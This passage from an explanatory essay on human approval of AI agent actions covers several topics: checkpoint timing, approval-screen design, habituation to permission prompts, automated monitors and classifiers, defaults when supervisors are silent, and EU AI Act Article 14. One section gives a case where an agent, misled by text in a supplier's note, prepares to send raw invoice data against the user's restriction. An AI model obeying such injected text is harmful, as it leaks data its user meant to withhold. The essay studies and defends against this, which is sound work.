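In a trial, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. The agents got 87.5% to 93% of steps right, so only about a third of tasks would have finished without a mistake. The average task took 229 seconds with the calculated checkpoints and 265 seconds when people checked only at the end. The checkpoints reduced task time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. Of the 48 people, 39 preferred the checkpoints.

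The only downside this model counts is time, and it assumes that the agent can redo a wrong step. That assumption holds for a shopping cart but not for a sent email. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work should consider mandatory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. For irreversible effects, the commit point is the latest time to ask, and a model like theirs can only help decide whether to ask earlier as well.

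Most agents that Zhou and colleagues reviewed let the user check only at the end, after the agent had acted. Unless the effects were staged, a "no" at that point comes too late to prevent them. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, also warn that a supervisor may see only the final output when the important event was an earlier tool call or a delegated subtask.

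### When every step looks fine

A person who approves actions one at a time can let through a harmful sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. The agent, misled by text in a supplier's note, copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks for approval to send it to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable. The request is forbidden only because of where the file's contents came from, and the approval prompt doesn't show that.

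The proposed remedy, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, is an approval screen that assembles the relevant history. It quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact file and recipient. Just above the buttons, a sentence states the combined effect, in this case that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind that sentence. The reviewer still has to judge whether the action breaks the restriction, because the screen doesn't show that.

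Hossain and colleagues tested it with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four screens. Each person made 12 decisions, six of them about requests that broke the user's restriction.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 52 of 120 | 108 of 120 | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
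| Also the restriction and a log in time order | 39 of 120 | 105 of 120 | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| The ledger, with the same facts as the log | 29 of 120 | 103 of 120 | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The ledger's contribution, which is the difference between the last two rows, is uncertain. Hossain and colleagues estimate that it lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, after adjusting for differences between tasks and people. Their 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The gain in comprehension could also be zero. The evidence that the ledger sped up decisions is a little stronger, with an estimated saving of 5.4 seconds and an interval from 0.1 to 11.0.

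The ledger didn't help reviewers catch violations that depended on a chain of steps. They approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a file that has passed through several others.

Half of the requests in the study were forbidden, a much higher share than a real office would see. If only 10 requests in 1,000 were forbidden and reviewers behaved as they did in the study, they would approve between five and six of those ten with the short description, and between two and three with the ledger. They would also refuse about 80 harmless requests with the short description and about 140 with the ledger. In practice, reviewers who rarely see a forbidden request would probably refuse fewer requests of both kinds.

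The volunteers saw correct statements about what each action would do. In use, a monitor has to infer those effects by recording every tool call and tracing what each file was made from. Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately, without participants. It detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported too little evidence to judge the other six. It raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless cases.

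When the monitor blocked actions by itself, including those it couldn't judge, runs with a forbidden effect fell from 52 to 6 of 120 with one agent and from 58 to 7 with another. Each agent finished four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. The tests used small models and scripted cases, and the monitor did much worse when part of the record was missing. Even so, a company with such a monitor could let it block clear violations and have the supervisor decide the cases where evidence is missing. Her answer adds most in those cases, if she can get that evidence.

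### The fiftieth prompt

People often accepted computer prompts without reading them long before AI agents existed. Hossain and colleagues cite a field experiment, *Trained to Accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010), as evidence that people accept consent dialogs by habit when they look like familiar boilerplate. They also cite *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), a large field study of browser warnings, which found that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design. Habituation is therefore worse for some warnings than others, and approval prompts for agents tend to have the features that encourage it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line.

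Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and the software replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but testers who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts.

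Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an automated classifier reviews each action before it runs. The classifier blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic's published totals let us calculate how often the person and the classifier agreed.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 |
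| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the person had reviewed every command after the classifier, they would have stopped six more commands, raising the total from 937 to 943.

Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default. The testers may also have cared less than real users, because they weren't protecting their own projects. And the danger was visible in the command, which makes it easier for a classifier to catch. A supervisor may know something that isn't in the request, such as that the customer already had this refund in March. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

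Evidence from real projects is less dramatic. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents over about seven months. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall.

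Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains the rise in approval rates, because the reviewers whose rates rose also tended to comment less. But better code would also get more approvals and need fewer comments, and the study did not directly measure code quality. The median time before a review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests waited longer in a queue. A longer wait leaves more time for the facts behind a request to change before it is approved.

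Many users also stop approving actions one by one. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so they were evidently still watching. But interrupting the agent can't recall an email it has already sent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had become less careful over time and sometimes skipped review under deadline pressure. Repeated approval is therefore poor evidence that a person wants the software to stop asking.

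### An hour of approvals

Part of the problem is limited time. If a supervisor has T seconds for approvals and receives n requests, she can spend an average of T/n seconds on each. With one hour a day for n daily requests, that is 3,600/n seconds.

| Requests in the hour | Time for each | Compared with the median times in the ledger study |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 seconds | Ample for any of the screens |
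| 100 | 36 seconds | Just enough for the ledger |
| 200 | 18 seconds | Just enough for the short description |
| 400 | 9 seconds | Too little for any of them |

With 200 requests in the hour, she has 18 seconds for each, about as long as the volunteers who approved more than half of the forbidden requests. At 33.2 seconds each, she can answer about 108. The table shows that a better screen is of little use to someone without time to read it, but not how a person under pressure would decide, because the volunteers set their own pace.

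The company can give her more time for each request by asking fewer questions. Kodathala and colleagues simulated ten-task sessions in which fatigue made approval more likely after each prompt. Fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones covered the actions that mattered. The researchers assumed the rate of fatigue instead of measuring it, and the policies ranked differently when that rate changed.

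For the account closure, asking the supervisor one question about the staged refund, email and deletion would be better than asking three, because it takes less of her time and shows her how the effects fit together. Software can do routine checks, such as whether the refund amount matches the account, before she sees the request. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests showing in the approval prompt whether an action can be undone, which would help her decide where to spend her time.

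### When nobody answers

If the supervisor doesn't answer, the software should withhold most irreversible actions, because the company can still pay a refund later but may not be able to recover one it has already paid.

A small calculation shows when this holds. Let q be the chance that the supervisor would have said "no", H the harm if an unwanted action goes ahead, and D the harm from delaying a wanted one. Treating silence as refusal is better when

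qH > (1 − q)D

If the supervisor rejects 5% of refunds, a wrong refund costs $400, and a day's delay costs $5 in goodwill, then paying without waiting for an answer has an expected cost of 0.05 × $400 = $20, while waiting has an expected cost of 0.95 × $5 = $4.75. These numbers are invented, but the gap is typical of irreversible actions that can wait.

The log should distinguish an unanswered request from a rejected one. Under clause B2 of the approval contract, a rejected refund must never happen, but one that nobody answered can reasonably come back the next morning. Similarly, when cancelling a run withdraws an open request, Joshi wants the software to tell the model that nobody refused it. He also recommends that software never answer a request on its own. A phone notification can reach an absent supervisor sooner, and one of the safer designs he considers lets the supervisor refuse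 an action from a locked phone but not approve it.

Refusal by default is wrong when delay does irreversible harm. Anthropic's autonomy study lists responding to fire emergencies among the uses of agents, though some of the recorded activity may have been simulated. For example, an agent might detect a fire in a warehouse at night and ask the manager for permission to call the fire brigade. If he is asleep and the software treats his silence as a "no", the warehouse burns down. If there is a 5% chance that the alarm is false, a false alarm costs $1,000, and waiting during a real fire causes $500,000 in damage, then calling without an answer has an expected cost of $50. Waiting has an expected cost of $475,000.

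The software still shouldn't treat silence as consent. The manager should give the agent permission in advance to call the fire brigade without asking, and only for fires. The call is then no longer a gated effect, so it doesn't break the approval contract. In less extreme cases, the agent can take a reversible step while it waits. If a payment key leaks overnight, for example, the agent could suspend the key, which a supervisor can undo, and wait for her answer before deleting it permanently.

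### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight only for systems that the law classes as high-risk. The consolidated text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that people can monitor such a system, recognise their own tendency to rely on it too much, override or reverse its output, and stop it "in a safe state". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I.

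Article 14 has no general rule that approval must come before an action. Its one explicit rule on order concerns remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. For other high-risk systems, the provider and the organisation using the system have to work out what effective oversight requires. A person can override an irreversible payment only before the commit point, and an approval gate is one way to give them the chance to do so.
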